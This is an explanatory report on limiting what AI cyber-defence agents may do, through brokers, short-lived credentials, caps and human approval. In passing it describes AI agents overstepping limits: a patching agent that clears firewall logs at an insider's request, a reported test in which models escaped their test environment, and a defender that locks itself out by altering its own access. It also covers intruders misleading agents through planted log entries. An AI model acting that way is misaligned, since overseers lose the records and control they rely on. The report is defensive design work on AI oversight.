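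The instructions for such contests give the model the password. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes a prompt that contains the machine's address and root password. The prompt also tells the defender to check regularly that services are still running and to back up files before changing them. These precautions are sensible, but the defender can ignore them, and anyone who obtains the prompt also obtains root access.

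These contests reward patching, which often requires deep access to the machine. Containing the intruder at the example firm required much less, since the AI only had to isolate two hosts and disable an account. Giving a contest defender root is convenient for a 15-minute match on a disposable machine, but it isn't evidence that a defender on a company network needs root to stop an intruder from spreading.

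### Changing what the defender may do

The most direct way to measure how much a permission helps a defender is to run the same defender against the same attacker with and without it. No published study appears to have done this for the permissions that matter most here, such as isolating servers, disabling accounts or running commands on a domain controller. A few experiments have changed which actions the defender can take, but for other reasons.

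Tholl and colleagues added the actions Isolate, Unisolate and Patch to CAGE 2. The defender loses 0.2 points for isolating a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise host and 0.5 for an operational host, so the penalty rises with the host's importance. Patching a host once gives the next attack on it a 30% chance of failing, and each attack then weakens the protection. To test whether a more realistic simulator could still train a defender, they trained one in both the original and the modified simulator, and it learned about equally well in each. The result doesn't show whether isolation improved the defence, because they also removed the decoys and changed the reward scale.

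Bates and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines. One group of defenders could scan the network and restore machines, while another could also place decoys. Among defenders trained with a simple reward for an uncompromised network, decoys reduced the average number of compromised machines from 4.6 to 2.7. With each of the other four rewards, the average was slightly higher with decoys, though the differences were within the margin of error. The extra permission helped only defenders trained to use it well. Decoys are also among the least dangerous things a defender can control, so the result is weak evidence about the power to disable accounts.

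Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closest to varying access on real machines. They used language models as both attackers and defenders, and tried three arrangements:

- **Chokepoint.** One defender worked from a single host on an important route through the network.
- **Per machine.** Every host had its own defender, which protected only that host and didn't coordinate with the others.
- **Host manager.** One defender had root access to every machine and could change all of them in parallel.

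The per-machine arrangement divides authority among several defenders, while the host manager arrangement gives it to one. In 60-minute tests without a defender, the attacker captured all the flags (files that prove access to a machine) on one network of 6 hosts and another of 30. With the most effective arrangement, it captured none on either. But the arrangements differ in the number of defenders and how well they can coordinate, as well as in access. A better result for the host manager could be due to its view of the whole network rather than its root access, and a better result for the per-machine defenders could be due to using 30 models instead of one.

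The same team ran tests on commercial training networks for military and business customers. The attacker took over all 16 hosts of a military intelligence network when there was no defender, and none when there was one. On a business network, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software and alias2-mini, a smaller model they also tested as a defender.

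On the business network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Claude and removed malware that Claude had left in place. It still lost 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as were lost with no defender. It never changed the network's credentials, and it locked itself out. If it already had the power to change credentials and didn't use it, more access wouldn't have corrected that mistake. A safeguard that stopped the defender from altering its own access might have prevented the lockout.

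## Lending authority instead of granting standing access

An AI defender can have an action carried out without holding the credential for it by sending a request to a broker, a small program on a separate server that checks each request against fixed rules and carries out those that pass. The broker obtains a credential for the action and lets it expire afterwards. This is a form of just-in-time access, in which a permission lasts only for one task or a short time. A standing administrator account, by contrast, works at any time for anyone who has its password. The small services suggested earlier for collecting logs and for refusing releases from isolation would be brokers, and Prinos and Brush's checking program did a similar job in their laboratory.

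### From request to expiry

Suppose the AI defender at the example firm finds the hidden program on the employee's laptop and wants to isolate the laptop.

1. The AI sends a structured request, with fixed fields for the action, the laptop's identifier, the alert that justifies isolation and a unique request number. The broker rejects a request that has a missing field or names an unknown action. It doesn't interpret free text, so it can't mistake a sentence planted in a log for an instruction. An intruder may still fool the AI into sending a well-formed request to isolate the wrong laptop.
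2. The broker checks who is asking. The AI signs the request with its own key, and the broker looks for that key in a register of approved agents. If the key isn't there, the broker refuses. If an intruder has stolen a valid key, this check passes and only the remaining rules limit the damage.
3. The broker applies the rules. It checks that this agent may isolate this host, that the request is within the hourly cap and that any person whose approval the rules require has given it. It takes the host's group from an inventory that the AI can't edit. If the inventory wrongly lists a new domain controller as a laptop, the broker will allow a dangerous request. If the inventory is unavailable, the broker should refuse and page the on-call analyst, which leaves the intruder on the laptop until the analyst responds.
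4. The broker obtains a short-lived credential from the identity service. For Microsoft's EDR product, this is the one-hour token with the Machine.Isolate permission. The broker never passes it to the AI. If the identity service doesn't respond, the broker can't isolate anything.
5. The broker orders the isolation and later looks up the result. If the isolation fails, the broker alerts the analyst. If the broker crashes and restarts, the request number lets it find out whether it has already sent the order. Isolating a laptop twice is harmless, but resetting a password twice could lock out somebody who had just received the first new one.
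6. The broker records the request, its decision and the result in a log that the AI can't change. It should write the first entry before it acts, so that a crash can't leave an unexplained isolation. If the log store is down, the firm has to choose between acting without a central record and not acting. For a laptop, the broker could act and keep its own copy of the record until the store returns.
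7. The broker discards the token. If it fails to do so, a thief who finds the token can use it for an hour at most. The laptop stays isolated after the token expires, until somebody releases it or a separate timer does.

Expiry protects against a stolen token, but not against somebody who controls the AI defender and can simply request another. Until someone notices the capture, the attacker can get any access the broker's rules allow. The rules and caps therefore matter more than how long each credential lasts.

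### The six-agency guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend much of this design in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance covers AI agents in any job, from approving payments to installing patches. The agencies want agents to use just-in-time credentials for privileged actions and prove their identity again before each one, and they want a central service to check every request as it arrives. In one hypothetical case, a customer-support agent relies on permission checks made at start-up. An intruder who takes over one of its components uses the old approvals to reach account functions that should require a new check each time.

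The agencies recommend giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. If several agents share a key, the firm can't tell from a log which of them isolated a laptop, or cancel one agent's access without cancelling the others'. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, published further interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. SC Media UK reports that in this advice the NCSC also calls for a distinct identity and short-lived credentials for each agent, and for a way to halt agents immediately.

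The joint guidance also recommends separating agents' duties into roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. At the example firm, the Reader would search telemetry, the Orchestrator would direct the investigation and propose responses, and the Actuator would send requests to the broker. Because the Reader may encounter text written by the intruder, it would have no power to act, and the Actuator would receive only structured proposals.

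An intruder can still mislead the Reader with a false log entry, and the Reader's report may then lead the other agents to isolate the wrong host. This resembles what the agencies call a confused deputy, a trusted agent tricked into using its power on someone else's behalf. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a framework for recording what security AI may do, has a rule against this that bars an agent from using another agent to do anything it could not do itself. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid an Orchestrator that can't isolate hosts from directing an Actuator that can. A more workable safeguard is to have the broker independently look up the alert and refuse the request if the alert concerns a different host.

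The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. The system's designers or operators, not the AI, decide which actions need a person's approval. Agreement among agents means little if they all run the same model and read the same records, because one planted entry could deceive them all. A second agent is a better check if it works from different evidence, such as network flows instead of host records.

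The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, so that a defender with one small permission could not grant itself the rest. They want agents to have no write access to logs either. In another of their cases, a company gives a patching agent broad write access to its devices. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. With a broker, the AI does not need to write to the log, because the broker makes the entries.

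The agencies don't measure how much these precautions reduce harm, and they acknowledge that methods for testing the security of AI agents are still developing.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

*Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a Microsoft blog post by Pavan Kalyan Chilakalapalli dated 23 November 2026, proposes a similar design specifically for network defence. Chilakalapalli presents it as a reference pattern, not a Microsoft product or official framework. The design separates reading, reasoning, deciding and acting, with independent controls on each stage. AI agents can gather evidence, explain it and recommend a response. A fixed policy outside the language model then scores the risk, and people approve actions with serious consequences. The final stage can carry out only actions on an approved list.

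The six agencies would let a group of agents approve an action with moderate stakes. Chilakalapalli instead keeps authorisation outside the language model, so an intruder gains less by deceiving several agents at once. However, the policy's risk score may draw on analysis the agents wrote, so a deceived agent could still influence the decision. The example firm could avoid this by basing the score only on facts the broker can look up, such as the detection rule that fired, the host's group and the number of recent isolations.

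Fixed rules also depend on good records. Chilakalapalli warns that missing identity logs or outdated asset ownership records can lead a sophisticated agent to "a precise answer to the wrong question". The same gaps would mislead the broker. Chilakalapalli recommends starting with simulated telemetry and measuring the risk of unsafe actions as well as the security benefit.

### Whether isolation is a low-risk task

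The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this would rule out even a read-only AI defender, because telemetry can contain passwords and reveal employees' movements.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an OpenAI test in which AI models had got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The directorate still described agentic AI as a potentially powerful aid to defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's privileges as confidence and assurance grow.

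Isolation could be one of those lower-risk uses, depending on the host. In the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, gives five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action. Martin (2026) lists them in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the example firm, they might apply as follows.

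| Criterion | One employee's laptop | File server | Both domain controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person | Up to 400 people | Everyone |
| Impact of a mistake | Some lost work | Work on shared files stops | Logins fail across the firm |
| Criticality | Usually low | High | Very high |
| Predictability | Good, unless the laptop depends on a VPN | Depends on what else the server runs | Poor, because so much depends on them |
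| Reversibility | Usually quick | Quick to reconnect, but interrupted work may be lost | Uncertain if administrators can't log in |

Isolating one ordinary laptop is plausibly a low-risk task, unlike isolating the file server or the domain controllers. But isolating 400 laptops one at a time would shut down the firm's work even if each request looked harmless, so the task stays low-risk only if something limits the total number of laptops isolated.

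*The Security Autonomy Matrix* treats isolation as recoverable because an AI can reconnect the host with the same product. It puts stopping a program in a stricter class because nothing can restore the program's memory. At the example firm, the broker refuses the AI's requests to release hosts, so isolation would also fall into the stricter class, even though an analyst could reconnect a laptop in minutes. The harm of a mistake depends more on how quickly anyone can undo it than on whether the AI can.

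Chismon is more cautious. According to Martin, he thinks agentic defence isn't ready to be relied on and that nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. An attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails, but a bad firewall rule can break the business it was meant to protect. Microsoft, by contrast, says its automatic system contains tens of thousands of attacks a month by isolating users and devices, with a confidence rating of 99.99%. That rating doesn't count mistaken isolations, but the volume shows that automatic isolation is already routine, at least when a vendor's own detection system triggers it.

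### A permission policy for the example firm

The firm can turn these judgements into rules for the broker. The policy below covers all 424 hosts. Its numbers are illustrative, and a firm with a larger night shift or more fragile servers would choose different ones.

| Group | What the AI may request | Who or what approves | How long it lasts | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 employees' laptops | Isolation | The broker's rules, after a high-confidence alert | 12 hours, unless an analyst extends it | 5 an hour, 20 at once |
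| IT staff's 10 laptops and their ordinary accounts | Isolation or disabling | On-call analyst | Until an analyst reverses it | 2 an hour |
| 20 servers | Full or selective isolation | On-call analyst | 4 hours, unless an analyst extends it | 2 an hour |
| Packaging-line workstation | A firewall block | Production manager | 1 hour, unless the manager extends it | 1 an hour |
| 2 domain controllers and the backup server | Antivirus scan | The broker's rules | One scan | 1 an hour |
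| Other employees' accounts | Disabling | The broker's rules, after a high-confidence alert | Until an analyst enables the account | 5 an hour, 20 at once |
| Ordinary service accounts | Disabling | The broker's rules, after a high-confidence alert | Until an analyst enables the account | 1 an hour, 3 at once |
| Administrators' and emergency accounts | Nothing, though the AI can alert an administrator | – | – | – |

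IT staff have their own row because a mistake there could cut off the people who would correct other mistakes. The limit on simultaneous isolations is necessary because an AI that isolated five laptops an hour, for 12 hours each, could keep 60 off the network without breaking the hourly cap. Twelve hours is long enough for an analyst to examine a laptop the morning after a night-time alert, but somebody still has to be on call on Saturdays, or an infected laptop will reconnect when its isolation expires.

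In the example intrusion, the AI could immediately isolate the laptop and disable the stolen service account. It would need the analyst's approval to isolate the file server, and waiting for that approval is worthwhile in only some intrusions.

The permissions themselves also expire after 90 days. From then on, every action the AI could take alone requires a person's approval until a named manager renews the policy. Before renewing it, the manager should check the AI's record of correct and mistaken isolations. The manager should also review the policy early if the firm replaces the AI model. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* has a similar rule but applies it to searches too, which would be impractical here because one investigation may involve dozens of searches.

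The firm doesn't have to grant these permissions at the start. Under the matrix's sample policy for isolation, an analyst must at first approve every request. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident by itself, and the firm may revoke that permission after two false isolations in a quarter. A quarter without a serious intrusion may provide too few isolations to judge the AI's accuracy, so the firm could add rehearsed attacks.

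### Blast radius with and without a broker

Suppose an intruder captures the AI defender at night, when nobody is watching, and uses every permission that doesn't need a person's approval. Within about four hours, the intruder reaches the defender's limits of 20 laptops, 20 employees' accounts and 3 service accounts. If the laptops and accounts belong to different people, 40 of the firm's 400 employees can't work normally in the morning, and up to three programs have stopped. The table compares this with what happens if an intruder captures the broker or a domain administrator's account with standing access.

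| | AI defender | Broker | Domain administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 20 laptops isolated | All 424 hosts isolated in under five minutes | Control of nearly every host |
| Accounts | 23 disabled | All employees' and ordinary service accounts disabled | Control of every account, and new administrators |
| Data | Telemetry readable | Request records readable | Most data readable, and open to encryption or deletion |
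| Repair | Reverse 43 actions and replace the AI's keys | Replace the broker's credentials, reconnect the hosts and enable the accounts | Rebuild trust in the directory, possibly over weeks or months |

A captured AI could also do harm by ignoring a real intrusion, and no limit on its permissions prevents that.

The broker becomes a new concentration of power, since whoever controls it can cut off the whole firm or reconnect hosts that an intruder controls. It therefore belongs in tier 0, with the domain controllers. But it is much easier to protect than the AI. It contains no language model, reads no emails and accepts only a few kinds of request, so a programmer can examine all of its code. The firm can also require two people to approve any change to the broker's rules.

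The comparison above assumes that the broker's credentials cover only isolation, scanning, the firewall blocklist and disabling the listed accounts. If the firm gives the broker a domain administrator's password for convenience, the benefit disappears, because the standing access still exists and anyone who captures the broker gets all of it.

The firm could divide the broker's power further by using Microsoft's device groups to limit the broker's everyday credential to the 390 laptops. For a server, the broker would need a second credential, which the identity service would issue only after the analyst approved. The analyst would have to approve in the identity service itself, because a captured broker could forge any approval that passed through it. This would reduce the harm a captured broker could do alone, but it would add another system to maintain and another way for an urgent request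 to fail.

### When the attack doesn't fit the rules

Narrow permissions work only against attacks that somebody anticipated. If ransomware reaches 30 laptops in ten minutes, the AI must stop after isolating five under the example policy, even if it has correctly identified all 30. If an intruder takes over the software that manages the laptops, as happened at Stryker, the right response may be to suspend an administrator's account in that software, but the broker has no such action.

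The firm can set up wider permissions in advance and switch them on only when needed. For example, an analyst could declare an emergency and raise the laptop cap to 100 for one hour, after which the broker would restore the normal cap automatically. The AI could also propose an action that isn't on the list by sending the analyst the evidence and the exact steps, and the analyst could carry it out from an ordinary administrator's account. This lets the firm use the AI's judgement on an unforeseen attack without giving the AI the power to take unlisted actions itself.

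If nobody answers the page, though, the remaining 25 laptops stay connected. A higher cap would have let the AI disconnect them, but it would also have let a captured or mistaken AI disconnect more people on any other night. The firm can partly make up for a low cap by leaving its EDR vendor's automatic containment on, since that doesn't go through the broker, but it then accepts the much wider authority that the vendor's system already has.

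Permission to isolate hosts and disable accounts still helps against many intrusions that nobody has seen before. Such narrow permissions work less well against an attack on the management or identity systems themselves, because the useful actions there are harder to list in advance and more dangerous to delegate.

### When the identity service is down

A broker that borrows every credential depends on the identity service that lends them. If that service fails, or an intruder locks the firm out of it, the broker can finish what its current token allows but can't obtain another. An intruder might cause such a failure deliberately before starting the ransomware.

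Making the broker independent of the systems it defends is a better precaution against outages than letting it keep a long-lived credential. That credential would restore standing access on a machine that intruders have good reason to attack. If the broker logs in through the cloud directory, it can still isolate laptops when both domain controllers are down. If the cloud directory fails, the firm needs a person who can log in to the firewall with a local account or unplug a cable in the server room.

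The firm also needs emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for when ordinary administrators can't log in. Microsoft recommends having at least two and keeping them only in the cloud directory. In its operations guide, these accounts hold the Global Administrator role permanently and don't belong to any particular person. The firm deliberately keeps this standing access, the most powerful kind, because it can't borrow permissions when the lender is unavailable.

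Emergency accounts can fail too. Earlier advice exempted them from multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but Practical 365 says Microsoft no longer allows this. It also warns that relying on any outside system puts emergency access at risk. The example firm could keep a physical security key with each password, in two different safes, so that nobody needs a working phone network to log in. Cloud accounts won't work if the cloud directory is down, so the firm should also protect the built-in Administrator account of its on-premises directory for emergencies.

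Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for testing emergency accounts every quarter, and changing their credentials every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change. Otherwise the firm may discover during an attack that a password has expired or an alert doesn't work. The firm should log and investigate every use of an emergency account.

The AI defender can watch the sign-in logs and page several people as soon as somebody uses an emergency account. It should have no access to the passwords and no way to disable the accounts. If an intruder steals one of the accounts, an administrator can use the other to disable it, as long as the firm stored the two passwords separately.

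## When the defender may act without asking

The example firm's policy permits its AI defender to isolate both laptops and servers, but the AI has to ask an analyst before it isolates a server. A person can approve a type of action months ahead, approve a single request during the attack, or let the AI act and review the result afterwards. Asking during the attack gives somebody the chance to catch a mistake, but it also gives the intruder more time. The broker enforces whichever arrangement the firm chooses.

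### How fast intrusions move

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois with thousands of servers. At 03:42 an attacker found a database that accepted a username with no password. Two minutes later they downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious, and used the server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. That scan set off the first alert. An analyst recognised the intrusion and cut the server off at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours later. By then the attacker had used the server to guess passwords over 5,164 connections.

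The NCSA's SOC is staffed around the clock, but more people work during the day. Among roughly 90 attacks with a known hour, more began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

Attackers have since automated more of the work. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 describes agentic offensive frameworks, tools in which language models carry out stages of an attack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving them at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. CISA does not say how quickly these intrusions spread. With more targets under attack, a company that runs SOCs for many customers may receive urgent requests from several of them at once.

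*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a UK government test of whether AI models can break into a hardened company network by themselves. The simulated network, called Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, and the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

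Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching the network and responding. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it gave them no login credentials. The result shows that such attacks are now cheap and need no human skill, but it can't show how soon a defender would have noticed one or whether isolating a host would have stopped it.

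Not all of these times justify acting within seconds. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack that began at six in the evening would finish at about half past nine the next morning. An analyst who answered a page within half an hour could probably have interrupted it, if an alert had fired early enough. Waiting is much more dangerous once an intruder controls an administrator's account or a management tool, because the intruder can then damage much of the network at once, as happened at Stryker. But a defender looking at one suspicious laptop doesn't know how close the intruder is to gaining that control.

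### How sure the defender has to be

To stop attacks in time, an AI defender has to act before it is certain, but acting on every suspicion would interrupt people needlessly. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being real. Let *C* be the loss a needless action causes, and *L* the loss the firm avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person.

- If the defender acts, it causes a needless cost with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
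- If the defender waits, the firm suffers the extra loss with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*.

Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Isolation also interrupts work during a real attack, so *L* should be the loss avoided minus the loss from that interruption. *L* should count only the damage that would happen while the defender waits for an analyst to answer. If an analyst can answer within minutes, *L* is much smaller than the total harm the intruder could do.

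The table applies the rule to a laptop and a domain controller at the example firm, using invented costs. In the rows with an analyst on duty, 5% of the damage is assumed to happen before the analyst answers.

| Host and situation | *C* | *L* | Act alone if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, nobody available | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% |
| Laptop, analyst on duty | $2,000 | $10,000 | 17% |
| Domain controller, nobody available | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 33% |
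| Domain controller, analyst on duty | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |

With the same permission and evidence, the AI may therefore be right to act alone at three in the morning, when staff are harder to reach, but to ask first at noon.

The laptop result doesn't depend much on the costs. If a needless isolation cost five times as much, the night-time threshold would still be only about 5%. The domain controller result is more sensitive to them. If losing all logins for a day cost $2 million instead of $500,000, the night-time threshold would rise from 33% to 67%, and few firms know that cost to within a factor of four. The rule also treats a loss of $1 million as ten times as bad as a loss of $100,000, so a firm that could not survive a week without logins should set *C* higher than the financial loss alone.

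### Rare attacks and the need for a cap

A threshold of 1% is hard to reach when real attacks are rare. Suppose a large organisation receives 100,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its AI defender flags 99% of the real ones and 1% of the others. On an average day, it flags 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so a flagged alert has just under a 1% chance of being real.

That is almost exactly the night-time threshold for a laptop. If the defender isolated a laptop for every alert it flagged, the organisation would lose about $2 million a day to 1,000 needless isolations and avoid about the same amount in damage. The defender would fall far short of the 33% threshold for a domain controller. To reach it, the defender would have to lower its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000 while still catching 99% of real attacks.

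The calculation also counts each isolation as a separate $2,000 cost, which becomes inaccurate long before the thousandth. A colleague can take over the urgent work of one offline employee, but nobody can cover for 200, and a technician who needs ten minutes to check and reconnect each laptop will need more than 33 hours for all of them. If every isolation after the twentieth cost $20,000, the threshold for the next one would rise from 1% to 9%. A defender that considered each laptop separately would keep isolating them at the 1% threshold.

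False alarms also tend to arrive together. A single faulty detection rule or scheduled scan can raise the same alert on every laptop, and the repeats add no evidence to the first alert. At the NCSA, major peaks in alerts in early 2022 came partly from scans for a newly discovered flaw and partly from the centre's own logging systems.

A threshold for each alert therefore can't replace the cap in the firm's policy. The cap makes the AI stop and ask a person when its estimates are least reliable. Thirty alerts in ten minutes may mean a bad rule or the worst moment of a real attack, since CISA also lists high-volume bursts of activity as a sign of an AI-run intrusion. A person who knows that somebody changed a rule that morning can often tell which it is.

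### The study behind the alert figures

Prinos and Brush cite 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of them associated with true attacks, as evidence that false alarms overwhelm analysts. That rate is similar to the example of 10 real alerts in 100,000. Both of the cited figures come from Yang and colleagues, who studied 115.6 million alerts that the NCSA's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022.

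The two figures describe different periods. The average of 134,000 alerts a day comes from before September 2020, when the centre had no automatic blocking. The 0.01% comes from December 2020 onwards, when the average was about 25,000 a day and 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts belonged to successful attacks. Those 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and the database break-in produced 1,101 of them.

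Real alerts at the NCSA therefore came in clusters rather than at a steady rate of a few a day. On nearly all of the 578 days in the later period, no alert belonged to a known successful attack. If attacks on the example firm are similarly concentrated, automatic isolation will cause only interruptions in most months, but may save the firm on a single night. The firm could then learn from a quiet quarter how often the AI defender makes needless isolations, but almost nothing about the damage it prevents.

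Most of the other alerts were correct detections. About 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and at least 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the detected activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test that the centre had ordered. The remaining 24% had no clear cause and could include attacks that the SOC missed. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports that the practitioners interviewed also attributed most false alarms to benign triggers.

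An AI defender could dismiss many benign triggers if it knew what was normal for the organisation, but often nobody has written that down. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts and were not on the SOC's list of authorised scanners. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments or SOC members had set up.

These proportions may not hold elsewhere. The NCSA runs an unusually open network so that researchers around the world can log in. The study also covers network alerts, not alerts from EDR products, and the network monitor missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the study.

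### What security teams and products already automate

The NCSA decides which actions need approval by what they block. Its automatic system cuts off network addresses associated with certain high-confidence alerts, and it handled 44.9% of all alerts in the later period without a person. According to Yang and colleagues' figures, about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. That is a high rate of needless action, but it counts alerts rather than blocked addresses, and one address can cause many alerts. The centre can probably tolerate this rate because blocking an outside address usually interrupts little of its own work.

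During the database break-in, this system stopped the attacker's scan of the centre's other hosts. It left the compromised server connected until the analyst acted, even though the server set off 1,100 alerts in about four hours, compared with 0.14 for the average host. A rule that compared each server's alerts with its usual number could probably have disconnected this one much sooner. The SOC has since added an automatic rule that blocks the type of login attempt the attacker made from the server.

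Microsoft's automatic containment goes further, since it isolates hosts and contains accounts inside the network. The table compares the available figures.

| Who acted | Time from first alert | Needless actions | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSA's automatic blocking | Real time | About 39% of the alerts it handled | Research study of one SOC |
| NCSA analyst, database break-in | 3 hours 27 minutes | None in this case | One incident in the same study |
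| Microsoft's automatic isolation at QNET | 128 seconds | Not given | Vendor's choice of a successful case |

These figures don't show how much faster automation is in general, because each response time comes from a single incident. They also leave out how often Microsoft's system isolates hosts by mistake, which customers can't easily work out. Prinos and Brush note that a customer can set the overall level of automation and exempt particular accounts, but can't see why the product contained a particular user.

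Microsoft is more cautious about blocking policies that customers choose themselves. According to Prinos and Brush, it recommends running each policy in log-only mode for 30 days and counting the false positives before letting it block anything. The example firm could test its AI defender the same way, by recording every isolation the defender would have ordered and having analysts judge each one. The share they judge correct is an estimate of *p*, and a better guide than the AI's own statement that it is 95% confident.

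### Preapproved containment and its critics

Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that AI should detect and repair intrusions at machine speed without human approval at every step. Aubley is the chief executive of Sevii, which sells such a system, and says the system fixes problems in minutes instead of hours or days. The article gives no test results. Aubley also says attackers get an average head start of 241 days, but a delay that long must come mostly from failing to notice the intruder, which removing an approval step wouldn't change. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also calls for defenders to detect, respond and recover at machine speed, and says this will require coordination.

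Australia's advice sounds like the opposite, because the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to require human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". It also tells them to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Taken literally, the two recommendations conflict, because isolating a laptop changes its state even if an analyst can reverse the change in a minute. They are consistent if approval in advance counts as human approval for narrow, reversible actions. The directorate seems to allow for this, since it suggests AI could run several response procedures in parallel at machine speed while people keep control of high-impact decisions.

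CISA recommends that organisations designate authorised users to carry out containment actions that they have already approved and tested. At the example firm, preparing to isolate the file server would involve these steps:

1. The manager responsible for the server agrees in writing when the SOC may isolate it and for how long.
2. On a quiet Sunday, staff isolate the server, check which other services fail, and reconnect it.
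3. They add any connection that must survive, such as the one to the backup server, to the rules for selective isolation.
4. The firm names the people who may order the isolation during an incident without asking the manager again.

Approving and testing the isolation in advance removes the wait for a manager's decision and makes the effects of a mistake much easier to predict. The firm still has to wait for a designated user to wake up and act. CISA does not say whether an AI could be one of those users. The firm would have to decide separately whether to let the AI order the isolation itself, even if it has already approved and tested the action.

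The positions are fairly close in practice. Aubley would let AI repair low-risk machines automatically but have people approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems, which is roughly the example firm's policy. The positions differ more on untested actions. Aubley criticises fixed response procedures because they take months to write and may be obsolete by the time they are ready, and prefers an AI that works out its response within the firm's rules. CISA's approach works best if attackers keep using familiar techniques, as CISA reports they do. The Zero Energy test suggests this may change, because Thesis9 reports that both Astra models did original security research and built their own tools to get in. But a new method of attack doesn't always require a new response, because isolating a host can stop an intruder from spreading regardless of which flaw let it in.

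### Why human approval can fail

An approval step protects the firm only if the approver examines the request. After automatic blocking, the NCSA's SOC still faced nearly 13,800 alerts a day with nine staff. Even if all nine worked an eight-hour shift every day and divided the alerts evenly, each would have less than 20 seconds per alert. People can't give informed approval at that rate, so if an AI asked about every alert, their approval would be a formality.

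The Australian Signals Directorate lists oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI among the risks of using AI in defence. It advises buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. An analyst may start refusing a defender's requests unread if nearly all of them are needless. Accurate requests can also lead to careless review, because an analyst who finds 99 of every 100 correct may start approving them unread and miss the one that isolates a healthy domain controller.

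Even a careful approver has to decide before the facts are known. At the NCSA, the analyst cut off the database server about an hour before anyone confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. For attacks after 2016 with recorded dates, the later investigation took 53 days on average. Asking a person brings in somebody who may know things the AI doesn't, such as that the strange traffic is a test the firm paid for, but the decision is still uncertain.

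The firm can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. It could use the broker's rules for low-stakes cases and combine all the requests from one intrusion into a single decision. The approval screen should show the original log records beside the AI's explanation, since the agents that Wang and colleagues tested often left out evidence they had found. The firm could occasionally insert requests it knows are wrong. If analysts approve most of these, the approval step is adding delay without much protection.

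### Levels of autonomy

Several frameworks grade an AI's independence on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. The autonomy matrix that supplied the previous section's sample isolation policy has five levels, which the examples apply to the firm's policy.

| Level | Who does what | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | A person does everything | Using an emergency account |
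| 1. Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts | Disabling an administrator's account |
| 2. Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action | Isolating a server |
| 3. Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | Isolating employees' laptops, up to the cap |
| 4. Independent | The AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards | Searching telemetry |

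The firm has to set a level for each type of action, because a single level for the whole defender would either make it ask before every search or let it isolate servers without asking. The biggest increase in authority is from level 2 to level 3, where the defender no longer needs approval for each action.

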